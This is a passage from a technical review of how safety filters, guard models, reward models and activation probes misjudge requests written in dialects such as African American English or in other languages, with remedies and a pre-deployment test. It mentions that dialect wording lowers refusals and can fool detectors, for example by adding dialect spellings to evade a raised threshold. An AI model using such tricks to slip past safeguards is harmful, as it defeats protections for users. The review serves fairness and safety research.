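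Some of the increase may come from register. One harmless prompt about a boy on a skateboard scored 0.05 in Standard American English and 0.92 in AAE. The translation described him as "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", which is casual English rather than AAE grammar. Another prompt, about a girl with a plate of pizza, went from 0.07 to 0.90 when translated into Chicano English. The translation used "lil" and "sittin", spellings that many casual writers use, and dropped the phrase "indoor candid food portrait".

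Kim and colleagues did not test casual Standard American English, so the audit can't separate the effect of dialect from that of casual register. The harmless originals also contain many photographic terms, such as lens settings. Translating these terms into ordinary sentences could remove words that NSFW-T associates with harmless pictures.

OpenAI's service flagged between two and six of the 2,400 harmless prompts in each variety, too few to compare. It detected harm slightly less often in dialect, with the largest drop in Jamaican English. Detection also fell outside English, from 31.9% in Standard German to 24.1% in Bavarian, and from 27.7% in Modern Standard Arabic to 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic.

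Kim and colleagues also tested two safeguards that act while a system generates an image. PromptGuard, which adds learned safety vectors to the prompt's embeddings, made images match the request noticeably less well for 20% of harmless prompts in Standard American English and 40% to 50% in the dialects. This is a coarse measure of censorship, because changes in style or quality can also weaken the match. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the image itself, noticeably weakened the match for at most 1% of harmless prompts in every variety.

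With no safeguard in place, automated image classifiers rated the images from dialect prompts about as safe as those from the original prompts. The text filters were therefore probably reacting to the wording rather than to a change in the requested scene.

### Dialect or unusual text?

To check whether the filters react to any unusual text, Kim and colleagues compared each dialect version with a misspelled version of the original prompt, as described earlier. These are the changes for AAE, in percentage points:

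| Filter | Harmless, AAE | Harmless, typos | Harmful, AAE | Harmful, typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | +16.8 | 0.0 | +16.5 | −3.8 |
| LatentGuard | +4.3 | +3.1 | +15.1 | −3.6 |
| OpenAI | −0.1 | +0.1 | −3.1 | −1.2 |

Typos had almost no effect on NSFW-T's false alarms, in AAE or any other dialect, so unusual text can't explain them.

Typos alone raised LatentGuard's false alarm rate by 3.1 points. That leaves only 1.2 points of the increase for AAE prompts, or about 29 of the 2,400 prompts, that might be specific to the dialect. For Chicano, Indian and Jamaican English, typos caused more false alarms than the dialect did. Kim and colleagues conclude that filters penalize features of dialect rather than unfamiliar text in general, but LatentGuard's false alarms give that conclusion little support.

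However, typos and AAE affect LatentGuard differently. Typos raised the flag rate for harmless prompts and lowered it for harmful ones, which makes the two harder to tell apart, whereas AAE raised both rates. The similar false-positive rates could therefore have different causes. Either way, an AAE speaker's harmless prompt would be about twice as likely as usual to be flagged.

For OpenAI's service, typos accounted for over a third of the lost detection in AAE and more than half in Jamaican English.

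Kim and colleagues also argue that unfamiliar grammar can't be the cause, because Indian English had so little effect on NSFW-T. The harmless prompts are better evidence for this than the harmful ones, which hardly changed when GPT-5.4 translated them into Indian English. The harmful prompts' average cosine similarity to the originals in CLIP's embeddings was 0.97, compared with 0.81 for AAE. The harmless prompts changed more in Indian English (0.75), and NSFW-T's false-positive rate still barely changed.

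### Reward models

Reward models score a chat model's replies during training. Many calculate the score from a language model's internal state, as probes do, although training a reward model usually adjusts the whole network. If a reward model scores text in African American English inaccurately, the chat model trained on those scores may also refuse the wrong requests.

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. They counted how often each model gave the better reply the higher score, first in the original English and then after using a rule-based system to convert the prompts and replies to African American English (AAE). Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points and by as much as 7. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

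The errors went in both directions. When a user requested the PIN of a partner's iPhone in standard English, a reward model preferred the reply that refused, but when the request was in AAE, it preferred one that gave a PIN. Another model compared replies to someone looking for a place to euthanize a sick dog. It preferred a sympathetic reply that suggested talking to a vet when the request was in standard English, and a refusal when it was in AAE.

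The conversion had changed only the replies, not the question about the dog, so that error can't be a reaction to how the user wrote. A detector that screens requests would have received the same text both times.

Faulty conversion may also explain some of the lost accuracy. All 17 models favored standard English on the machine-made texts, but on texts that people had translated, six models scored AAE significantly lower and nine scored it significantly higher.

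### Text classifiers and disinformation detectors

The results of newer tests of text classifiers mostly match those of the 2019 Twitter studies. *How AI Fails* (2025), a paper about a teaching tool, compared a toxicity classifier's false-positive rates on AAE and Standard American English. The rate was higher for AAE at every threshold except the extremes, so choosing a different threshold would not have removed the gap.

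The amount of dialect in a text also seems to matter. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested models that detect emotions in text. One model, SpanEmo, had a false-positive rate of 25% for texts with few AAE features and 60% for texts with many. The most accurate models wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in AAE, and joy less often. Texts with more AAE features may also differ in topic or swearing, so these results don't isolate the effect of grammar.

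Disinformation detectors show how easily the direction can change. Lucas and colleagues tested 16 detectors on true and false texts that software had converted into 50 English dialects. The table gives the main type of error that increased, with the average increase in percentage points:

| Training texts | Test texts | Main change | Average increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | Written by people | More missed disinformation, in 33 of 50 dialects | 1.4 |
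| Standard English | Written by AI | More false alarms, in all 50 | 0.6 |
| Standard English | Both | More missed disinformation | 5.1 |
| Dialects only | All | More false alarms, in 43 of 50 | 4.7 |
| Dialects and standard English | All | More false alarms, in all 50 | 11.3 |

A few detectors account for much of the larger averages. RoBERTa and XLM-R missed 27 and 29 points more disinformation when the test combined human and AI texts. dEFEND's false alarm rate was 43.5 points higher after training on both dialects and standard English. RoBERTa mostly raised false alarms when its training texts were all in dialect, but mostly missed disinformation when they also included standard English.

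In a sample of 27,020 false alarms caused by dialect, the detector's confidence was above 95% for 81% of them, so a slightly higher threshold would have removed few of these errors.

Some of the results for language models without special training are hard to interpret. Lucas and colleagues report that Mistral 7B missed 99.3% of disinformation in dialect, but also give it an F1 score of 78.3%. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms. Their score is an average over true and false texts, so a model that missed nearly all the false ones could score at most about 51%. As discussed earlier, many of the converted texts may also contain features that don't belong to the dialect.

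### Moderation systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues studied languages rather than dialects, but they measured both types of error using sentences that native speakers had written or checked. Two of the three authors work at Tuteliq, which builds moderation systems, so they have a commercial interest in finding weaknesses in existing ones.

The harmless sentences resembled hate speech, for example because they quoted a hateful remark in order to criticize it. The hateful ones contained no slurs or swearing. These are the results for two guard models in four of the languages, as percentages:

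| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B, harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B, hate missed | PolyGuard, harmless flagged | PolyGuard, hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2 | 8.6 | 60.7 | 0.7 |
| German | 31.0 | 15.9 | 65.4 | 5.5 |
| Arabic | 28.7 | 63.4 | 69.0 | 15.9 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9 | 77.1 | 56.7 | 40.0 |

The false-positive rates are high partly because the sentences were difficult and both models were built to judge requests to a chatbot rather than hate speech.

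Qwen3Guard could barely tell hateful Hindi sentences from harmless ones, even though its false-alarm rate was lowest in Hindi. Its AUROC was 0.54 in Hindi and 0.59 in Arabic, compared with 0.84 in English. Native speakers who labeled the same sentences were right 92% of the time in Hindi and 86% in Arabic, averaged over the hateful and harmless ones.

The gap between the best-served and worst-served languages was wider in the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard than in the smallest version. In nine of the languages, the average AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.81, but Arabic improved by only 0.04 and Hindi did not improve.

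PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and it missed more hate there than in any language except Hindi.

### Do chat models refuse dialect speakers more often?

A model's own refusals are less directly relevant to this question, since refusing a request is not the same as recognizing harm. The evidence does not show that chat models refuse AAE speakers much more often.

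Haq and Saldías report that dialect cut refusals to almost zero, an effect they call a "dialect jailbreak". That figure is a statistical model's prediction. Their counts for Gemma 3 12B, the only one of their two models that refused anything, give a different picture:

| Instruction | Refusals out of 2,201 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, no stated identity | 100 | 4.5% |
| AAE | 119 | 5.4% |
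| Colloquial Singapore English | 18 | 0.8% |
| Standard American English, "I'm Black Male" | 637 | 28.9% |
| Standard American English, "I'm White Male" | 455 | 20.7% |
| Standard American English, "I'm Singaporean Male" | 414 | 18.8% |

The large drop in refusals appears only relative to prompts that stated the user's identity. Compared with plain standard English, refusals were lower for Colloquial Singapore English and slightly higher for AAE.

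Even these counts are weak evidence about safety. The task was to complete the beginning of a sentence from Wikipedia, and most of the "refusals" were replies such as requests for the full prompt. The model cited a policy or said it could not help in only 38 of the 1,743 refusals. Three of those 38 were responses to AAE instructions and five to plain standard English ones. The prompts that stated an identity also added "I need help with this", which may have encouraged Gemma to start a conversation.

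Kondapally and colleagues found a similarly small difference in refusal rates when they asked models to judge the people who wrote tweets. Llama 3.1 8B refused 42% of the time for tweets in African American English and 39% for their Standard American English versions. When given both versions together, it refused 11% of the time for each. Most refusals were objections to profiling people, not responses to danger in the tweets. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 almost never refused.

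For harmful requests, the concern is that models refuse too rarely. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) translated 400 English prompts into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, which is based largely on English. Most of the six models refused less often in these languages than in English, and more attacks succeeded. When a model did not give a harmful answer, it was often because it had failed to understand the request, particularly in Yoruba.

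### Why the direction varies

Dialect can change a detector's score in two ways. The detector may associate the dialect itself with harm, which raises the score of everything written in it. It may also fail to recognize harmful content in an unfamiliar form, which lowers the score of harmful texts only. A simple formula combines the two:

score = r × content + s

Here *content* is the score the text would have in standard English minus the average score of harmless texts. r is the share of content that the detector still detects in the dialect, and s is the amount the dialect adds to or subtracts from the score. An average harmless text has zero content, so only s affects its score.

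The table applies this to the invented detector from the section on how style enters a score, whose harmful and harmless averages are 4 units apart:

| Effect of the dialect | r | s | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1.0% | 95% |
| Association with harm | 1 | +0.6 | 4.2% | 99% |
| Association with harmlessness | 1 | −0.6 | 0.2% | 86% |
| Poorer recognition | 0.7 | 0 | 1.0% | 68% |
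| Association with harm and poorer recognition | 0.7 | +0.6 | 4.2% | 86% |

(For simplicity, the table applies r to each group's average and leaves the spread of scores unchanged.)

LatentGuard's results for AAE look like an association with harm, since both rates rose by about as much as a single shift would produce. OpenAI's results look more like poorer recognition, though a small negative s is hard to rule out because the service flags so few harmless prompts that the rate could hardly fall further.

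Training data affects both s and r. The classifiers in the 2019 studies learned from tweets in which AAE often appeared with the label "offensive", which would make s positive. A detector trained on few examples of harm in a dialect is likely to have a low r. Sabadin and colleagues tested an extreme case, a list of offensive words. It flagged 53% of harmless English sentences and missed 61% of hateful ones. In Arabic, where it matched few words, it flagged 4% of harmless sentences and missed all the hateful ones.

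This is also why results for one dialect don't carry over to another. A detector's training data might contain AAE mostly in abusive tweets, Indian English mostly in news articles, and almost no Jamaican English. Each dialect would then have its own r and s, and these would differ for a detector trained on other data. A probe's r and s would also depend on how the chat model represents the dialect, so they can't be predicted from the figures above.

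### How the same speakers can face both errors

In the last row of the table, the detector raises four times as many false alarms on dialect text as on standard English and misses nearly three times as many harmful texts. Changing the threshold can't fix both problems, because raising it enough to bring the false-positive rate back to 1% would reduce the true-positive rate from 86% to 68%.

PolyGuard's results in Arabic resemble this case. The results for the three filters that Kim and colleagues tested don't clearly resemble it, because no dialect had both significantly more false alarms and significantly less detection on the same filter. But people use more than one service, so an AAE speaker could face extra false alarms on a website that uses NSFW-T and weaker detection on one that uses OpenAI's service.

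Sabadin and colleagues argue that over-flagging and missed harm both occur because systems judge a message by its words and form instead of by what it does. They acknowledge that the evidence for the two errors comes largely from different groups of speakers. Over-flagging is best documented for dialects of English, and missed harm for languages with little training data. The claim that the same people usually suffer both is therefore mostly an inference.

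When the text is a request to a chatbot, false alarms and misses also don't always harm the same people. A false alarm always affects the person who wrote the request, but if a probe misses an AAE speaker's request for help with a weapon, the victims could be anyone. Hate speech in a dialect, by contrast, is often aimed at others who speak it, so a moderation system that misses it leaves that community exposed to it. Missed chatbot requests put the dialect's speakers more directly at risk when the danger is to the user, as with a question about self-harm, or when someone asks for a scam message that will sound familiar to people in the community.

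## What reduces the effect of style, and at what cost?

The best-supported remedy is to train a detector on harmful and harmless requests written in the same styles, so that style no longer predicts the label. The evidence comes from text classifiers and guard models. Only one of the experiments in this table used activation probes, and it dealt with alarming keywords, not dialect:

| Remedy | Tested on | Style tested |
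|---|---|---|
| Correcting labels or filtering examples | Text classifier | AAE |
| Balancing dialects in training | Text classifier | Five dialects |
| Training on every wording under both labels | Guard models | Explicitness |
| Adversarial training | Text classifier | AAE |
| A separate classifier for AAE | Text classifier | AAE |
| Requiring evidence across a passage | Activation probes | Technical keywords |

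### Correcting the labels

If raters wrongly labeled harmless AAE as toxic, a developer can change the labels. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* tested this on the Founta tweets. The researchers had GPT-3 translate AAE tweets labeled toxic into standard English, and they relabeled a tweet as harmless if a classifier judged its translation harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. The researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average.

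They compared relabeling with two other approaches. One kept only the third of the tweets that a classifier found hardest to label correctly, on the theory that easy examples teach shortcuts. The other trained the classifier alongside a helper model that saw only the estimated dialect, so that the classifier had less reason to learn dialect itself, and then discarded the helper. The last column gives the share of tweets flagged for African American authors minus the share for white authors, in percentage points:

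| Method | False-positive rate on AAE | Gap between authors |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 5.4 |
| Dialect-only helper | 16.1% | 5.1 |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 5.3 |
| Relabeled data | 12.7% | 3.7 |

Relabeling did best on both measures and lowered the F1 score by less than one point.

The other methods fell short partly because the features they tried to suppress also carry real information. Using a helper model given only swear words cut the false-positive rate on tweets containing such words from 65% to 44%, but it also cut overall accuracy from 94.2% to 89.7%. Cleaner data did not reliably produce a fairer classifier. Training on the hardest third of the data lowered false positives on AAE but left the gap between Black and white authors almost unchanged.

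GPT-3's translations often removed swearing as well as dialect. For example, "Retweet if you fuck with this" became "Retweet if you like this". The classifier may therefore have learned from the relabeled data to tolerate some swearing rather than AAE grammar. The researchers advise against using their method in practice, because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE and could add toxic language. They recommend human translations and raters who speak AAE.

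Developers of activation probes could adapt the idea to labels that language models write. They could have the model label each request in both dialects, then send the pairs with different labels to someone who speaks the dialect. This would not help if the labels are correct but the harmful examples contain more slang than the harmless ones.

### Balancing the examples

Kim and colleagues tested whether a filter over-flags dialect because its training data contains too little of it. They retrained DistilBERT, the small language model behind NSFW-T, on about 4,150 prompts and varied the share written in Standard American English.

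Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all examples, so a handful of dialect prompts hardly matters. Group-balanced sampling instead draws equally from 12 groups, one for each combination of six varieties and two labels. A third method, GroupDRO, uses the same sampling but minimizes the error of whichever group is doing worst:

minimize the largest of [ average error in group 1, …, average error in group 12 ]

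The table gives the average difference between a dialect's false-positive rate and the Standard American English rate, in percentage points:

| Share in Standard American English | Ordinary training | Balanced sampling | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 99.0% | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 99.5% | 5.24 | 3.00 | 2.93 |
| 100% | 11.47 | – | – |

At 99%, about 40 dialect prompts were enough to nearly close the gap, even with ordinary training. At 99.5%, with about two prompts for each combination of dialect and label, balanced sampling seemed to help, and GroupDRO added almost nothing. But the ten runs varied so much, with standard deviations of about 6 points, that even the drop from 5.24 to 3.00 could be due to chance.

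The task was also unusually easy because the harmful and harmless prompts differed in topic, and most versions of the classifier were more than 99.9% accurate. A detector that had to distinguish harmful from harmless requests on closely matched topics would probably need many more examples. GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect versions for both training and testing, so the classifier may have learned patterns in GPT-5.4's writing as well as the dialects.

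Balancing an activation probe's training data would not remove the overlap between style and harm inside the model. Adding more dialect text can reduce the effect of that overlap if the probe corrects for uninformative variation, as Fisher's linear discriminant did in the earlier worked example. Developers might therefore want a larger share of AAE in the training set than in their traffic.

### Putting every wording under both labels

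A detector can learn to treat a style as a sign of harm or harmlessness if that style appears under only one label in its training data. Karne showed this by fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on 450 of the 647 harmful requests described earlier and different sets of harmless prompts. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary prompts.

In the table, the second column covers held-out indirect requests that the protected model answers. The third gives false alarms on harmless prompts in indirect wording, and the fourth gives false alarms on XSTest, the set of harmless prompts with alarming words. The last column is the average share of harmful prompts caught on 24 other benchmarks:

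| Training data | Indirect harmful, caught | Indirect harmless, flagged | XSTest, flagged | Other benchmarks, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests at three levels of explicitness | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
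| The same, plus hard negatives | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |

A guard trained on harmful requests at all three levels caught nearly every indirect harmful request, but it also began to flag harmless prompts because they were worded indirectly. Rewriting the harmless training prompts at the same three levels removed most of those false alarms and kept most of the improvement in detection. Karne reports that the results also hold for Llama Guard 3.

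Hard negatives, harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, are a common remedy for false alarms. Karne added 1,350 of them to a guard's training data from OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusals. False alarms on XSTest barely fell, and the share of persuasively worded harmful prompts that the guard caught dropped from 36% to 3.5%. OR-Bench prompts approach dangerous subjects indirectly, much as persuasive attacks do, and all of them were labeled "safe", so the guard apparently learned to treat indirect wording as harmless. When Karne added the same prompts to training data that contained harmful requests only in their original wording, the guard caught just 4% of the indirect requests.

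A better version of the remedy used harmless requests with alarming words, also written at three levels, and penalized the guard when its scores on harmless text differed from the original guard's. This cut the XSTest rate from 9.4% to 4.8%, still far above the original 0.4%, but it also lowered detection of persuasive requests from 36% to 23%. The training data must also include ordinary text. When harmless requests with alarming words replaced it entirely, the guard gave 7% to 11% of ordinary chatbot prompts a score close to the maximum. Keeping false alarms at 1% then required such a high threshold that the guard caught only 40% of the indirect requests.

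For dialect, the equivalent would be to write every training request, harmful or harmless, in both AAE and Standard American English. Adding only harmless AAE prompts might reduce false alarms, but it could also train the detector to treat AAE as a sign that a request is harmless. The detector would then miss more harmful requests in AAE, which attackers could exploit.

Karne fine-tuned the guard, which changed its activations, and did not retrain any activation probes. A retrained probe can only weigh existing activations differently. But Schwarz successfully retrained probes on matched pairs, which suggests that much of the benefit of fine-tuning could carry over to probes.

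### Training a detector to ignore dialect

Adversarial training tries to remove dialect from what a classifier can use. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, one network turned each tweet into a vector, a classifier used the vector to predict abuse, and an adversary used it to guess whether the tweet was in AAE. The researchers trained the adversary, then trained the other two parts to minimize

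α × (error in predicting abuse) + (1 − α) × (distance of the adversary's guess from 50%)

and alternated between these steps. They set α to 0.05, so most of the weight went to confusing the adversary.

On the Founta data, the false-positive rate for "abusive" on AAE tweets fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and overall accuracy fell by about one point. On the Davidson data, the false-positive rate for "offensive" on AAE tweets rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. That increase is only about two tweets, because raters had labeled 97% of the AAE tweets in that test set toxic, leaving 49 harmless ones. But the method didn't help on a much larger sample of AAE tweets either.

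The adversary could still identify dialect to some extent. Its accuracy fell by only 2 to 10 points, and further training made the classifier much worse at detecting hate speech. We would expect this if the network represented dialect and abuse partly in the same way.

A simpler penalty pushes the classifier to give AAE tweets and other tweets the same distribution of scores. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) tested one on the Founta data. Average accuracy fell from 94.3% to 82.4%, and accuracy varied widely between runs. Matching the distributions may also be the wrong goal if the groups contain different shares of abusive tweets.

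With matched pairs, a developer could penalize differences between two versions of the same request instead:

training error + λ × average of [ score in AAE − score in Standard American English ]²

A larger penalty weight λ makes the probe less sensitive to dialect but gives it less freedom to detect harm. The penalty wouldn't require changing the protected model, so it suits activation probes better than adversarial training does.

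### Requiring evidence across a passage

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* addresses a different problem, which is that some probes flag a whole conversation because of a few technical terms. Its probe scores each token and averages the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens. During training, the conversation's score is the average of the eight highest-scoring windows, so one high-scoring window is not enough to give the whole conversation a high score. A second term in the training objective penalizes uneven scores in harmless conversations, which discourages isolated spikes.

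The windows overlap, so a single token with an extreme score can raise 16 of them, and the eight highest windows could all contain that token. The first rule therefore doesn't guarantee evidence from separate parts of a conversation, which may be why the second term also helps.

The researchers averaged detection rates over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, giving more weight to the low false-positive rates. On difficult biology conversations, the new probe scored 68% on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 54% for the best alternative probe. On Gemma 2 9B, its lead was less than one point. On general high-stakes conversations, the new probe beat the probe it was based on by about one point at most and trailed the best alternative by up to 1.4 points. It still made more mistakes on long professional discussions full of technical terms.

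Requiring evidence throughout a passage could help with an isolated slang word or swear word, but it probably wouldn't help with dialect grammar, which may be present throughout. If AAE added 0.6 to the score of every token, the average of every window and the average of the eight highest scores would also rise by 0.6. The penalty on uneven scores would hardly change, because the scores would be as even as before.

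### Projecting out a style direction

With a linear probe, a developer can remove the average effect of a style without changing the protected model. If d̂ is the style direction scaled to length 1, the new weights are

w′ = w − (w · d̂) d̂

Now w′ · d = 0, so adding the style vector to a prompt's activations no longer changes its score. This is a simple form of linear concept erasure.

How much projection weakens harm detection depends on how style entered the score. If it entered through an imbalance in the training data, the part of w that projection removes contains no information about harm. If it entered because style and harm overlap, harmful prompts really do lie further along the style direction, and projection discards that information. The gap between the harmful and harmless averages shrinks to √(1 − c²) of its original size, where c is the cosine between the style and harm directions.

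The table applies this to the earlier invented detector, whose averages are 4 units apart and whose threshold flags 1% of harmless prompts without the style. True-positive rates are for prompts without the style:

| Cause of the style effect | False-positive rate with the style, before | After | True-positive rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalance only (30% against 5%) | 1.9% | 1.0% | 95% | 95% |
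| Overlap, cosine 0.3 | 4.2% | 1.0% | 95% | 93% |
| Overlap, cosine 0.6 | 13% | 1.0% | 95% | 81% |
| Overlap, cosine 0.9 | 30% | 1.0% | 95% | 28% |

Projection does not weaken detection in the first row and weakens it only slightly in the second, but it makes the detector useless in the last. A developer can tell which case applies by checking how many harmful requests the probe catches after projection.

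In practice, projection would work less cleanly because it removes only the average shift. A request's score would still change if writing it in AAE shifts its activations in an unusual direction. Different features of a dialect may also need separate directions. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that constructions such as "ain't nobody" triggered models' preference for Standard American English more strongly than other AAE features. Its collection of 17,479 real AAE tweets with standard translations could help developers estimate these directions, although tweets aren't requests to a chatbot.

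In an experiment discussed earlier, Xenos and colleagues removed a topic direction from an imbalanced steering vector, and the vector's performance recovered, as expected from the first row. But in another, removing the harm direction from Karne's explicitness shift left about half of the shift's effect on the guard at moderate strengths, so a single direction may capture only part of a concept.

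### Rewriting the input

A system could translate every prompt into Standard American English before scoring it. Kim and colleagues indirectly tested this idea when they back-translated their dialect prompts to check them. OpenAI's moderation service classified the back-translation and the original prompt the same way in 98.9% of pairs. However, dialect had only a small effect on that service to begin with, and the dialect prompts were machine translations, which may be easier to reverse than real AAE.

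This remedy adds a lot of computation to an activation probe. Besides the computation needed for the translation, the protected model would have to process the translation as well as the original prompt, so the probe would lose much of its efficiency advantage over a guard model.

The translator can also introduce errors, such as softening a threat or refusing to translate. In the back-translation test, every available translator refused 13 of the 23,080 prompts, all among the most extreme. Flagging refused prompts would catch these, but the system would then depend on the translator to identify harm.

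*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* argues that translating input erases the dialect without removing the bias against it. This objection is strongest when the model also answers the translated version. If the system uses the translation only to calculate a score, the model can still respond to the user's original text.

### Using the user's dialect

Some remedies treat a prompt differently if it appears to be in AAE. Halevy and colleagues built a system in which a general classifier first checks every tweet. If it flags a tweet that Blodgett and colleagues' dialect model scores at least 0.6 for AAE, a second classifier makes the final decision. The researchers trained this second classifier on unlabeled tweets from African American users, then fine-tuned it on the AAE tweets in the toxicity data.

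On the Founta data, the false-positive rate for AAE fell from 22.9% to 18.3% with no loss of overall accuracy. But the test set contained only about 17 harmless AAE tweets, so the drop amounts to less than one tweet on average. On a larger test combining four datasets, the system flagged AAE tweets 2.78 times as often as other tweets, compared with 2.85 times for the general classifier alone.

The dialect model also caused some errors. In one run, the system misclassified 17 tweets classed as AAE, three of which were toxic tweets that the researchers thought were not in AAE. The general classifier had correctly flagged two of these three, including one that attacked Haitians with slurs, but the second classifier cleared them.

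Setting a separate threshold for each dialect is simpler. If AAE adds 0.6 to every score, raising the threshold for AAE by 0.6 restores both error rates. But no threshold can fix both errors if the detector also detects harm less reliably in AAE.

The correction also depends on identifying the dialect. In the invented detector, AAE raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 4.2%. If the dialect model recognized only 60% of AAE prompts, the rate would be

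0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 4.2% ≈ 2.3%

An attacker could also exploit the higher threshold by adding a few AAE spellings that cause the dialect model to misclassify the text but don't affect the probe. This would lower the detector's true-positive rate from 95% to 86%.

Someone also has to decide which dialect a user speaks. Halevy and colleagues note that AAE can serve as a proxy for race, so a system that infers users' dialect may in effect infer their race. European Union law gives special protection to data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, and an inferred dialect might qualify. In the United States, a company that applied different thresholds to AAE could be accused of treating people differently by race, even if it aimed to equalize error rates. The legal answers may depend on the product and on whether the company stores the inference.

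Asking users which dialect they speak would be more respectful than guessing, but many people switch between dialects, and attackers can lie. Relabeling, balanced training, adversarial training and projection largely avoid these problems because they need dialect labels only for training and test data, which can come from speakers who have agreed to take part.

### Adding a second reviewer

A second stage, such as the language models that Anthropic and Google use or have tested behind their probes, can remove many false alarms without removing the disparity between dialects. Suppose a probe wrongly flags 4.2% of harmless AAE prompts and 1% of other harmless prompts, and the second stage clears 90% of the false alarms in each group. The final rates are 0.42% and 0.10%, so harmless AAE prompts are still flagged 4.2 times as often. To make the rates equal, the second stage would have to clear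 about 98% of the AAE false alarms. If it cleared only 80% of them, and still 90% of the others, the ratio would double to 8.4.

The probe and the reviewer may well share some errors. A language-model reviewer may have its own biases, like the models Törnberg tested. In Anthropic's system, part of any shift in the probe's score also carries over into the final score.

Karne measured how often different detectors miss the same requests, using 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. Detectors were also tested in pairs, which flagged a request if either detector did. With total false alarms held at 1%, the best pair missed 163 requests, while the best single detector missed 153. In 15 of 21 pairs, the two detectors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated.

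gpt-oss-safeguard was a partial exception:

| Pair | Requests missed | Expected if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard and linear probe | 218 | 215 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard and attention probe | 201 | 203 |
| WildGuard and linear probe | 210 | 195 |
| WildGuard and attention probe | 205 | 186 |

A reviewer that reasons about a written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, might therefore correct more of a probe's mistakes than a conventional guard model. But these figures are for softly worded harmful requests that were missed, and the results could differ for false alarms on dialect.

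A second stage also can't recover harmful requests that the probe never escalates. Even if it clears every false alarm, people who write in AAE would still have more of their messages reviewed. If the reviewer is a person, they would lose some privacy as well as wait longer. Human reviewers should include people who speak the dialect, since raters in Sap and colleagues' study judged AAE tweets less offensive when they knew the dialect.

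### A test to run before deployment

A developer could combine the methods in this and earlier sections as follows:

1. Freeze the system that users will encounter, including the model, the probe and any second stage. Set the threshold on ordinary traffic and keep it the same for every style.
2. Write down the largest acceptable gaps before looking at any results. For example, the false-positive rate in AAE should be at most 25% higher than in casual Standard American English, and the true-positive rate at most 5 points lower.
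3. Collect 600 harmless requests on the dangerous topics that the probe covers, and write a harmful request to match each one. Some of the harmless requests should come from AAE speakers' real conversations, with their permission.
4. Have native speakers write or correct a casual AAE version and a casual Standard American English version of every request. Add a formal version to measure register, and a version with typos as a control for unusual text.
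5. Show readers one version of each request and ask what the writer wants. At least half of the readers should speak AAE. Correct any pair whose versions ask for different things.
6. Record the probe's score, whether the request reached the second stage, and the final verdict. For harmless requests, calculate the average shift from casual Standard American English to AAE, in standard deviations of ordinary harmless scores. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 0.5, then 600 pairs measure the average to within about 0.04.
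7. Add the measured shifts to the scores of a large sample of ordinary harmless prompts and count how many more cross the threshold. If scores follow a normal distribution and the false-positive rate is 0.05%, a shift of 0.04 means about 15% more false alarms and a shift of 0.1 means about 42% more. Check whether requests near the threshold shift by more than the average.
8. If the gap is too large, train a text-only baseline on the same examples to see whether they could explain it. Then add training requests in the affected style under both labels, and retrain the probe. If a gap remains, try projecting out the style direction and count the harmful requests that the probe no longer catches.
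9. Test the new probe on fresh requests by different writers, and include other dialects and indirect wording in case the fix has moved the errors to another style. Repeat the whole test whenever the protected model changes, because the probe depends on that model's activations.
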